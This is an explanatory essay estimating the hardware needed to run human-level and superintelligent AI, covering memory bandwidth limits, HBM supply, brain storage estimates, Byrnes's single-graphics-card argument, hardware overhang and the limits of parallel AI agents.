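According to Ma and Patterson, the speed of Nvidia's chips at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. The V100 could do about 140 operations at 16-bit precision in the time it took to read one byte from memory, and Reddi puts the figure for the H100 at about 295. A dense model serving one user needs only one or two operations per byte read.

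Engineers can add arithmetic capacity by putting more transistors on a chip, but memory bandwidth is harder to add because the data has to cross from one piece of silicon to another. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses very wide connections, with 2,048 data pins on the newest stacks. It becomes harder to manufacture as the stacks gain layers. Ma and Patterson found that a gigabyte of HBM cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, while a gigabyte of the older DDR4 memory had fallen to about half its 2022 price. The capacity of individual memory chips used to quadruple every three to six years, but quadrupling from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take more than ten.

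The gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth has kept growing, though less dramatically. Nvidia lists Rubin at 288 gigabytes of HBM and 19.2 terabytes per second, nearly six times the H100's bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* had reported 22 terabytes per second when Nvidia announced the chip in January 2026. An H100 does about 590 operations for every 16-bit number it reads, and Rubin does about 900 for every 4-bit number at its announced training speed. Comparing operations per byte would be misleading because Rubin's headline speeds are for 4-bit numbers, and a byte holds two of those.

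### How fast a full chip can produce text

An H100 reads its 80 gigabytes of memory at 3,350 gigabytes per second, which takes about 24 milliseconds. If a dense model fills that memory and each reading yields one token, the user gets at most about 42 tokens per second. Spreading a larger model over more chips doesn't raise the limit if the model fills all of them. With 800 gigabytes of weights on ten H100s, each chip still has to read its own 80 gigabytes, and the chips then have to exchange results. Putting the same weights on 20 chips, each half full, would double the limit to about 84 tokens per second, but the operator would have to pay for twice as many chips.

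A limit of 42 tokens per second is more than ten times as fast as a person talks, but it matters because a superintelligence might have to reason through millions of tokens to reach an answer. At that speed, a million tokens take about six and a half hours.

When a chip serves several users at once, Reddi gives the time for one step, in which every user gets one token, as

time = (weights + users × cache per user) ÷ bandwidth

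An H100 that holds a 70-gigabyte model has room for seven caches of 1.3 gigabytes each, one per conversation. A single user gets about 47 tokens per second. With seven users, the chip reads 79 gigabytes per step and produces 295 tokens per second in total, or 42 per user, which is only a tenth slower than for a single user. If each conversation were as long as a novel, not even one cache would fit in memory beside the model's weights.

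Mixture-of-experts models read less data from memory by splitting many of their weights into groups, called experts, and using only a few groups for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion per token. At 16 bits its weights fill 93 gigabytes, so it needs two H100s. Those chips could produce at most 72 tokens per second if they read all the weights for every token, but about 260 if they read only the active weights and these are evenly split between them. Mixture-of-experts models still need enough memory to hold every expert, because the next token may use any of them. The bandwidth saving shrinks when a chip serves many users, because their tokens use different experts and the chip ends up reading most of them.

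Faster memory raises the limit on how quickly a model can generate tokens. Rubin can read its whole memory in 15 milliseconds, which would allow 67 tokens per second from a dense model that filled it. On-chip memory raises the limit so far that communication between chips becomes the main delay. NVIDIA reports that a Groq 3 system produced 3,400 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion weights, and a context of 100,000 tokens. A single H100 with an 8-bit copy of the same model could read the weights only about 108 times per second. Hardware that can run one instance of a model quickly therefore exists, but a model with a trillion weights would need thousands of Groq 3 chips.

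### An exabyte of weights

The largest models now have about 10^12 weights. In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a model a million times larger, with 10^18 weights. At 8 bits each, the weights would take up one exabyte. Storing an exabyte on today's densest flash chips would cover about 250 square metres. Even if manufacturers could stack flash layers without limit, the memory would fill a cube more than 20 centimetres on each side. At one terabit per second, reading the model once would take 90 days. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody is likely to run or train such a model on computers that separate memory from processing, and they propose building the weights permanently into the hardware.

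The 90-day figure overstates the problem because it assumes one terabit per second, about a twenty-seventh of the memory bandwidth of a single H100. Holding an exabyte would take 12.5 million H100s, which together could read the whole model in 24 milliseconds, the time each one takes to read its own memory. About 3.5 million Rubin chips could hold the same amount.

Those numbers are comparable to what the industry already makes. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped between 2022 and the end of 2025 can read 70 million terabytes per second in total; 12.5 million H100s would account for about 60% of that. At $32 per gigabyte, an exabyte of HBM would cost $32 billion, excluding processors. World sales of DRAM, the family of memory that includes DDR5 and HBM, came to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026 at an average of $1.90 per gigabit. That is about 13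 exabytes, though only a small part of it was HBM.

Training the model is much less feasible than running it. At 16 bytes per weight, training would need 16 exabytes of memory, the capacity of 200 million H100s, before counting intermediate results. The 24-millisecond estimate for running the model also leaves out the time millions of chips would take to pass results to one another, which could easily be longer.

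Nobody knows whether a superintelligent machine would need anything like 10^18 parameters. Wright and colleagues acknowledge this but take the possibility seriously. One of their reasons is that the human brain has about 10^14 synapses, and its neurons behave in more complicated ways than the units of an artificial network. They therefore think it reasonable to suppose that human-level intelligence might take 10^15 parameters or more.

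### How much the brain stores

The simplest way to estimate the brain's storage capacity is to multiply the number of synapses by the information each can hold. In 2015 the neuroscientist Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in a sample of rat brain and concluded that they have about 26 distinguishable sizes. Since a synapse's size correlates with its strength, each could store about 4.7 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 26). With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the human brain could hold between 59 and 590 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 730 to 7,300 H100s, although a single H100 could match Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's arithmetic.

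A computer that copied the brain's wiring would also have to record which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes 37 bits, so the wiring takes far more memory than the synapse strengths, even if the computer lists synapses under the receiving neuron and stores only the sender. For 10^14 synapses, the wiring and strengths together take about 4×10^15 bits, or 520 terabytes. Published estimates of the memory needed for a full brain emulation range from about this level, 5×10^15 bits, to 10^28 bits, roughly 100 bits for every atom in the brain.

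A synapse's capacity may be far greater than the information it holds. Steven Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that an adult has learned less than about 100 billion bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes, which would be a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores things that a 2022 language model also knows, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. From the size of those models, he estimates that this part would compress to about 10 billion bits, and he multiplies by ten for the whole cortex. As a check, he calculates that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 gigabytes, and he suspects that people learn more slowly than that.

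He offers two explanations for the surplus of synapses. Synapses do calculations as well as store information, so if a thousand different calculations use the same fact, the brain may need a thousand synapses for it. Duplicated knowledge also takes up synapses. An artificial vision network can learn to detect edges once and apply the same weights everywhere in the image, but each patch of the brain's visual cortex probably has to learn this separately.

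In 2024 Byrnes weakened his claim after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of that many books might compress to only 3 gigabytes, but Peek could also recall phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes now prefers a limit of 100 gigabytes. He also accepted that a learner may benefit from much more capacity than it ends up using, because it can track many possible explanations and drop the ones that fail. He still thinks engineers could shrink the system once it has learned.

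Critics object that compact storage requires extra computation. In a highly compressed model, almost every weight takes part in every calculation, while a larger, less compressed network can use only the few connections that matter at a given moment. If the brain uses the larger design to save energy, a computer running a compressed model could store the same knowledge in less space but would have to do more computation per thought. For this reason, Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher whose comments Byrnes discusses, thinks that training a human-level system would take about 1,000 graphics chips, even if one chip could do the arithmetic.

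Byrnes replies that the brain doesn't seem to get more thinking out of each operation. Passing a token forwards and backwards through GPT-3 takes about 3×10^11 operations. If the cortex does 10^14 per second, a tenth of it does 3×10^12 in the 0.3 seconds that a thought might take, which is ten times as many. This comparison assumes that one such pass is equivalent to one thought, which is a guess, and it uses his own low figure for the brain. Other critics think he begged the question by assuming that a 2022 model already stored everything that human language ability requires.

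Existing AI gives Byrnes some support. A model with 10^12 parameters takes up a terabyte at 8 bits and has about a hundredth as many weights as the brain has synapses, yet it knows far more facts than any person does. Storing what a person knows clearly doesn't take 59 terabytes. This is weaker evidence about learning, since developers train these models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the brain's extra capacity might be what lets people learn from so much less. A machine that had to keep learning on the job could need 59 terabytes, or about 730 H100s, while one that only used what it already knew might need 100 gigabytes, or two H100s.

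### Supply and prices in 2026

Memory has become the scarcest part of an AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks what the four largest American designers of AI chips, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, buy from their suppliers. In late 2024 the main shortage was in advanced packaging, which joins processors and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side. TSMC, which does most of this packaging, then expanded, and HBM became the bottleneck in 2025. By the second half of that year the four designers were buying nearly all the HBM in the world. They used only about 11% of the most advanced processor wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, so they could get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers.

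Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of the four designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Under its most extreme price assumptions, the later share could be from 54% to 73%. Processors accounted for about 13%.

Ordinary memory became scarce too, because HBM is made on the same production lines. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip that cost $8.70 in October 2025 cost $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar. World DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while the amount of memory shipped rose only about 4%. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that AI data centres are on course to use roughly 70% of the year's DRAM. A Samsung executive expects HBM to rise from 20% of DRAM production in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027.

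The memory shortage will take years to ease because that depends on new factories. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that SK Hynix, one of the three companies that make about 90% of the world's DRAM, has sold its entire output through 2029. Analysts at Counterpoint Research expect the industry's capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, and SK Hynix's finance chief expects supply to fall short of demand until 2030. Sellers have an interest in predicting a shortage, but their customers are signing contracts of up to five years and paying a quarter or more of the price in advance. The chairman of Transcend, which buys memory chips to make its products, expects prices to level off but thinks they are unlikely to fall.

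Memory therefore limits how many AI chips companies can build, and how quickly each chip can generate text, more than processors do. Processors still limit the speed of much of training, and of reading a long prompt, because a chip can work on many tokens at once and use each weight many times after fetching it. Counting H100-equivalents by arithmetic alone can mislead because it ignores memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. Better memory in newer chips probably explains part of the difference. Epoch AI expects advanced processors to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, as chips such as Rubin move to TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines.

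## The argument that one ordinary computer would be enough

Some researchers think that software is the only missing part of a human-level machine, and that many people already own a computer that could run it. Their claim is about AGI, not superintelligence, but if one home computer could run a human-level system, a data centre could run a great many copies, and such a collective is one form superintelligence might take.

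### A 1982 processor and a 1995 home computer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the most extreme claims. In a conversation that Steven Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could probably write a program that runs on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982, and thinks as well and as fast as a person. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers eventually got AGI running on a home computer from 1995, though he didn't know whether this would take them a hundred years or a thousand.

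Byrnes found no written justification for either claim. One critic objected that a system that can see must perform at least a few operations on every pixel of every video frame. Even at 500 by 500 pixels and 30 frames per second, that is 7.5 million pixels per second, and a 286 ran at only about ten million clock cycles per second. Byrnes adds that a 286 could use at most 16 megabytes of memory. He suspects that this is too little to hold the knowledge a complicated world requires, and that the chip was too slow to work out the missing facts as needed.

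The 1995 claim is harder to refute. A home computer of that year did roughly 10^8 operations per second, 100,000 times less than the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. Yudkowsky could be right only if the best possible program is vastly more efficient than the one evolution produced, and nobody has ruled that out.

### Byrnes's case for one graphics card

Byrnes, who studies how AI could work like the brain, defends a weaker claim, giving a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 could run a human-level system at human speed. The RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022, does 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s and has 24 gigabytes of memory, which it reads at about 1,000 gigabytes per second. By "human-level" he means as good at inventing new science as the mathematician John von Neumann, a much higher bar than the median human. He also assumes that people have known how to build such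 a system for about three years and have used the time to make it efficient. He gave an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better.

His argument has four premises:

1. The brain thinks at a human level, so the computation it uses is an upper limit on what a machine needs.
2. That computation is no more than about 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly what the card can do.
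3. Everything an adult has learned would fit in about 10 gigabytes, which the card can hold and can read 100 times per second.
4. Programmers who understood the brain's method could write it in a form that suits a graphics card, without simulating neurons one by one.

Few people would dispute the first premise for a machine made of neurons, but for one made of silicon it depends on the fourth, because of the conversion problem that Carlsmith illustrated with the steel bridge. Byrnes mostly rejects the view, held by some, that evolution gave the brain finely tuned machinery that programmers will take a long time to match. He expects that a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error. He also doesn't think the brain is hugely wasteful, though leaving out jobs like smell might save a factor of two.

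He reaches 10^14 FLOP/s by choosing the low end of Carlsmith's ranges. He counts 10^14 synapses rather than 10^15 because the higher figure seems to rest partly on an unexplained number in a talk by Markram. He thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better average than 1. He allows one FLOP per arriving spike where Carlsmith allowed up to 100, partly because one model of the cortex's main neurons reduces their work to simple AND and OR operations. Multiplying these gives 10^13 FLOP/s, so 10^14 leaves some margin.

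Byrnes then argues that a program using the brain's method directly would need perhaps 100 times less computation than a simulation of the neurons. He doesn't justify the number, but in December 2025 he added an example with a saving of about that size. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to reproduce it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3,000-megahertz PC, while rougher emulators had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. However, the programmers of the rougher emulators knew which details of the console they could skip, and nobody knows that about the cortex.

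Other estimates imply that more than one card would be needed. Carlsmith's middle figure of 10^15 FLOP/s would take twelve cards. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that five years after its first demonstration, a human-level system would need 3×10^17 FLOP/s, or about 3,600 cards. Byrnes suspects that the forecasters assumed no important new algorithms, or that a giant language model could meet the site's lower standard by brute force.

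### Sparse connections and memory bandwidth

Jacob Cannell accepts 10^14 spikes per second as a fair estimate for the brain but denies that one RTX 4090 could process that many. The card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies full grids of numbers, and most possible connections between the brain's neurons don't exist. By Cannell's estimate, a grid that covered a patch of cortex would contain at least ten entries for every real synapse, nearly all of them zeros, and the card would spend time on the zeros too. The whole brain would need 10^15 entries. At 100 updates per second, that is 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

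A program could skip the zeros and fetch only the synapses that receive a spike, but then memory bandwidth becomes the limit. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 arriving spikes per second require 10^14 bytes per second, as much as 100 cards can read. Serving many users at once eases this limit for language models but wouldn't help a machine that runs a single mind. Storing a byte for each synapse would take about 4,000 cards.

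All these calculations assume that the program stores one number for every synapse, and Byrnes doesn't think a sensible program would. Neurons in the cortex form small columns of about 100, for example, and a programmer might replace a whole column with a few instructions. He also doubts that a mind has to consult everything it knows for each thought. People often need a reminder to notice that a painting looks like something they saw at school, so most of their knowledge seems to go unused at any given moment.

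Byrnes has raised his upper limit on how much information an adult has learned to 100 gigabytes, about four times the memory of an RTX 4090. He left his probabilities unchanged because he had already allowed for errors of that size. A gaming PC could keep the excess in its ordinary memory, but that is much slower, so this works only if the program rarely needs most of its knowledge.

Some language models already work this way. Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026) reports running a model with 748 billion weights on a single card at about 79 tokens per second. The weights take up 510 gigabytes, and reading all of them for each token would allow only two tokens per second even at the card's full bandwidth, so the program must be using a small share of them at a time. But the machine was not a gaming PC, since it had a server processor and kept 468 gibibytes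 of data in ordinary memory. That much memory would cost about $12,000 at late-2026 chip prices.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because it is a claim about a program that nobody has written. Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with far more hardware. If Cannell's objections are right, though, a few thousand cards would still be enough. At $2,500 each, the upper end of the price for a current top card, 4,000 cards would cost $10 million, which many companies could afford but households couldn't.

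### Chess programs and insect brains

Paul Christiano said in 2018 that a brain much smaller than an insect's could play chess much better than any person. In a rough check, Byrnes estimated that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess, probably has fewer than 50 million weights, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses.

That comparison covers storage but not arithmetic. AlphaZero examined tens of thousands of positions per second, and running its network at that rate takes more than 10^12 operations per second. Carlsmith's method would put a bee's brain at no more than 10^11. Ordinary chess programs, which can beat any human player while running on a phone, support Christiano better.

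People once saw chess as a test of the whole intellect, so it is a good example of how badly they judge which tasks need a lot of computation. Christiano was mainly interested in science. He thinks it makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He finds it conceivable that a machine as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would outcompete people at both.

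The chess result is weak evidence for this. Chess has a handful of fixed rules, and a program can play millions of practice games against itself and know for certain who won. A scientist has to know a great deal about the world and often has to wait for an experiment. Chess also gives some idea of how much computing power better software can save. A chess engine from 2016 could have won the 1995 computer championship with roughly a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Getting from an RTX 4090 down to Yudkowsky's 1995 computer would require reducing computing power by a factor of nearly a million.

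### Chips that are already installed

If someone published a program that ran a human-level mind on one graphics card, anybody with such a card could use it the same day. Researchers call existing computing power that could be put to use this way a hardware overhang, or compute overhang. Its size depends on how much computing power each mind needs. The AI chips shipped from 2022 to 2025 can together read 70 million terabytes per second. If bandwidth is the limit, they could run 70 million minds if each needs the bandwidth of one RTX 4090, or 700,000 if each needs that of 100 cards, as Cannell thinks. Gaming cards would add to these totals.

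Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that building AGI sooner would be safer, partly because less of an overhang would have built up. Byrnes thinks this argument fails if he is right about the hardware, because the overhang already exists. Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 RTX 4090s by the time Byrnes wrote, mostly to individuals. Legal limits on computation (described in a later section) would also be hard to enforce against people who needed only a gaming PC.

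### What one consumer card can run in 2026

Epoch AI found that, as of August 2025, the best models that fit on a single top gaming graphics card matched the scores the best models of any size had reached 6 to 12 months earlier. The real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

A year later the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion weights. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that it came within one point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion weights on that index, which combines several tests of useful work. It still trailed the leaders. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives scores of 57 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 58 for Alibaba's own largest model and 60 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

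Qwen 3.8 27B takes up about 17 gigabytes at four bits per weight, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory and reads 1.8 terabytes per second, so it could read the weights about 106 times per second. The remaining 15 gigabytes must hold the text the model is working on, which limits how long a job it can take on. The model is also slow. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists almost 29 minutes per task, though on the tester's own setup, not a gaming card.

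These results support Byrnes's third premise, since a great deal of knowledge and skill evidently fits in 17 gigabytes, but they are poor evidence that anyone could have built such a system with little hardware. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold per year, and they attributed about a threefold annual drop to better algorithms. Byrnes thinks most of that threefold drop comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, so somebody has to build the larger one first. Catching up is also much easier than leading. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing model's ability will fall about 20-fold in the next year, with a range of 2 to 200.

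### Finding the algorithm

Byrnes's 75% applies only once someone has found the algorithm, and his four premises don't address how hard it is to find. He took up that question in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he regards the human cortex as proof that a powerful and fairly simple learning method exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the genome is too small to specify a very complicated design. Yet the same unmodified brain took humans from farming to rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the brain works, but none has yet produced a program of much practical use.

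Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a method other than language models, and he guesses that method is 5 to 25 years away. Once it can do anything impressive, he thinks reaching superintelligence will take at most about 30 more person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, puts the same step at millions of person-years.

One objection is that if such a method existed, someone would have found it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable ideas rarely go unnoticed for long, but says it does happen, as with wheels on suitcases. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. Researchers used AI to prove it in November 2026. The proof fits his view that a solution can exist long before anyone finds it, but it counts against his prediction that language models will only be handy research tools and won't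 discover the next method themselves.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that weaker versions of the new method would come first and run on huge clusters. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger machine to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. The first version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, and closing that gap would take time. He cites AlphaZero as a precedent, estimating that it needed 30 to 300 times more computation to improve from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond the best player's.

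Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful. The brain's method might therefore consist of, say, 20 separate inventions, and researchers who had found a few of them would have a weak or very expensive AGI. A third replied that people who copy a finished design, such as a steam engine, may see no benefit until the last part is in place. Byrnes answers that the early versions will exist but nobody will notice them, because they won't do anything that language models can't already do.

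Byrnes added evidence from the history of language models in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that improvements to the core learning method since the Transformer, the network design that language models have used since about 2018, total only about a factor of ten. If researchers usually get close to a method's limit soon after finding it, a new method could quickly go from unimpressive to superhuman. He doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence.

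The same history gives a reason to doubt that a small team with a small computer would recognise the right method. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) repeated key innovations in small experiments and could account for less than a factor of ten. Byrnes thinks the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the model, so much of it would not show up on a small machine. He expects the next method to be different because it would need so little computation that researchers could test it repeatedly at full scale, but this is true only if he is right about the hardware.

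## How much hardware it would take to run a superintelligent system

Even if one graphics card could run a human-level mind, a superintelligence would have to do the work of a great many such minds. Genewein and colleagues' criterion for artificial superintelligence is that it outdoes ten years of work by tens of thousands of experts in a tenth of the time, which is roughly the output of hundreds of thousands of experts working at once.

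### An estimate from brains

Thirty thousand experts working for ten years put in 300,000 person-years, so a machine that has to finish the same work in one year must do the work of 300,000 people at once. If each person counts as one brain-equivalent, the hardware depends on the FLOP/s assumed for a brain. Carlsmith's main range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and an H100 does about 10^15, so the machine would need the computing power of roughly 3,000 to 30 million H100s.

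| FLOP/s per brain | H100-equivalents for 300,000 brains | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3,000 | 4.5 megawatts | $150 million |
| 10^15 | 300,000 | 450 megawatts | $15 billion |
| 10^17 | 30 million | 45 gigawatts | $1.5 trillion |

The power column is based on Colossus, xAI's data centre in Tennessee. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts in March 2025. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, about twice what the chip alone draws. The cost column is based on a newer site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. In 2026 Epoch AI listed it as the largest AI data centre it knew of, with the equivalent of about 700,000 H100 chips, 1.1 gigawatts of power and $35 billion in capital costs.

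New Carlisle therefore has more than twice the arithmetic speed that the middle row requires. The top row needs about as much electricity as 4,000 households. The bottom row would take 43 sites the size of New Carlisle and about nine times New York City's electricity use. It would also need twice as many H100-equivalents as existed worldwide at the start of 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put that total at just over 15 million. At recent growth rates the total would have passed 30 million in the autumn of 2026, but those chips belong to many owners and are already in use for other work.

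The table assumes that every simulated expert works the same hours as a human one. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year and a computer can run for all 8,760, so about 68,000 minds running without a break could put in the same hours. But Epoch AI fitted a model of chip performance to real tests, in work described below, and found that the chips achieved only about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. If memory bandwidth is the limit, the operator needs hardware for about 230,000 brains at peak speed, and the two corrections nearly cancel. If arithmetic is the limit, the operator needs hardware for about 105,000.

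Memory is a tighter constraint, especially in the top row. Three thousand H100s have 240 terabytes between them, which leaves 0.8 gigabytes for each of 300,000 minds, even if the weights took up no room. That is less than Llama 3 70B needs to keep track of a short conversation. Keeping a novel's worth of text in memory would take 43 gigabytes per mind, or about 160,000 H100s in total, however little arithmetic a thought requires. A cache compressed as tightly as DeepSeek's might bring this down to 16,000. If every mind had to store its own knowledge, at 59 terabytes each (the low estimate for the brain's storage), they would fill about 220 million H100s. Copies of one program avoid this by sharing their weights, but only as long as they don't each learn different things while working.

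The criterion also requires the machine to outperform the experts, so running as many copies as there are experts would be enough only if the copies were better than the experts or worked together better. If each copy were much better, fewer might be enough.

### An estimate from tokens

Another way to estimate the hardware is to calculate how many AI agents existing chips can run, which requires no assumptions about the brain. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) did this for Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's open model with a trillion weights. It counted only the 3.4 million Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold in 72-chip racks by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation between the H100 and Rubin.

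Reading a prompt mostly uses a chip's processor and writing the answer mostly uses its memory, so an operator can process one user's prompt while fetching data from memory for another user's answer. A batch of requests then takes roughly as long as the total processor time or the total memory time, whichever is longer. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, a rack's processors are fully occupied at about 870 simultaneous users, so it gains nothing from serving more at once.

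Epoch AI compared this calculation with 111 test runs on real hardware and cut its figure for one rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. It also assumed that nobody would accept fewer than 35 tokens per second. Dividing the world totals by 35 gives the number of agents that the chips could run at that speed:

| Prompt length | Tokens written per second, all Blackwell racks | Agents at 35 tokens per second |
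|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

Even with the longest prompts, these chips could run almost 50 times as many agents as the 300,000 experts in the first estimate. Running 300,000 agents would take about 71,000 Blackwell chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents, which is not far from the middle row of the brain-based table. This agreement is only weak evidence for the estimates, because one agent writing 35 tokens per second may not get as much done as one person.

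In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converted tokens into an equivalent number of human workers and estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

The number of agents will grow quickly in any case. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many agents the resulting chips could run. Using the most capable models, the agents could match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Because agents work without stopping, only about 33 million to 170 million of them would be needed to match those hours.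 The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. These figures are projections, and slow construction of data centres could delay the growth.

If one of today's agents were as good as an expert, the world would already have many times the hardware needed for an ASI. But the agents fall short of ASI. Genewein and colleagues say that the agents still struggle to learn continually, handle very long tasks and plan reliably, and more chips wouldn't directly fix any of these problems.

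### Work that has to happen in order

Suppose the copies were as good as experts. Ten times as many workers still won't finish a project in a tenth of the time if some steps have to wait for others. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel computers in 1967, and the formula now carries his name:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

Here s is the share of the original time spent on steps that must be done in sequence, and n is the factor by which the number of workers grows. If s is 5%, sequential steps take six months of the experts' ten-year project. With 300,000 minds in place of 30,000, the other nine and a half years shrink to 0.95 years, but the six months remain. The project takes 1.45 years and misses the one-year deadline. Meeting it would take 570,000 minds, 19 times the number of experts. If s were 10%, the sequential steps alone would fill the year, and no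 number of minds would be enough.

Faster minds could shorten sequential thinking, which extra copies can't do, but they need very high memory bandwidth. Higher speed doesn't shorten physical steps such as growing cells or building a chip factory. Genewein and colleagues point out that even entirely digital researchers have to wait for the results of larger and larger experiments.

Some projects can be done almost entirely in parallel. Genewein and colleagues mention Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines that AI agents translated from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Agents can translate many files at the same time and use the program's existing tests to check the results. Much of science is harder to divide this way, because researchers often don't know what to try next until they have seen the last result.

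### Coordinating the copies

The copies also have to tell each other what they have found. If each of 300,000 agents wrote a 100-token update and every agent read all of them, each would read 30 million tokens per round, 30 times the longest contexts in current benchmarks. Human organisations deal with this by having managers summarise. If each manager read 100 updates, only three levels of managers would be needed to cover 300,000 agents, though every summary would leave something out.

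Genewein and colleagues expect AI collectives to manage with fewer levels, since their members can exchange far more information than people can. Copies of a model can also pool what they learn by averaging their weight updates. But AIs may gain less than people do from working together. Human groups benefit from having members who know different things, while the specialisation in today's AI teams is often superficial, with one general model playing several roles. So far, AI teams have gained mostly from doing more things at once.

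In one experiment, groups of 16 AI agents did better than smaller or larger groups. *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article in the Croatian computer magazine Mreža, describes the game that researchers at NTT Research and Harvard used to study them. Each agent sees a piece of a national flag, and the group has to agree on the country. The game ends when at least 85% of the agents give the same answer for three rounds in a row, or when they run out of steps. Smaller groups didn't see enough of the flag, and larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming one another's guesses. A guessing game is very different from a research programme, and organising the agents differently might move the limit well beyond 16. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that 300,000 copies would perform like 300,000 well-coordinated experts, the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for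 the human side.

### Searching more and thinking longer

More hardware lets a program consider more possibilities, which ought to make it smarter if intelligence is largely a matter of search. But the number of possibilities usually multiplies with every step ahead. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking one move further ahead takes about 35 times as much work. A thousand times as much hardware lets a program look about two moves further ahead, or about four if it skips lines that can't affect the result.

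For this reason, Genewein and colleagues say, giving a brute-force search more computation fails in nearly every realistic problem, including chess. The big advances came from searching less, for example by training a network to judge a position without playing it out. Most hard problems have good approximate solutions that take far less computation than the worst case. Sometimes a new algorithm removes part of the computation. In 2026, AI systems produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the work needed to solve certain logic problems must grow exponentially with their size. If one of them is correct, large cases would take less computation to solve, without any new hardware.

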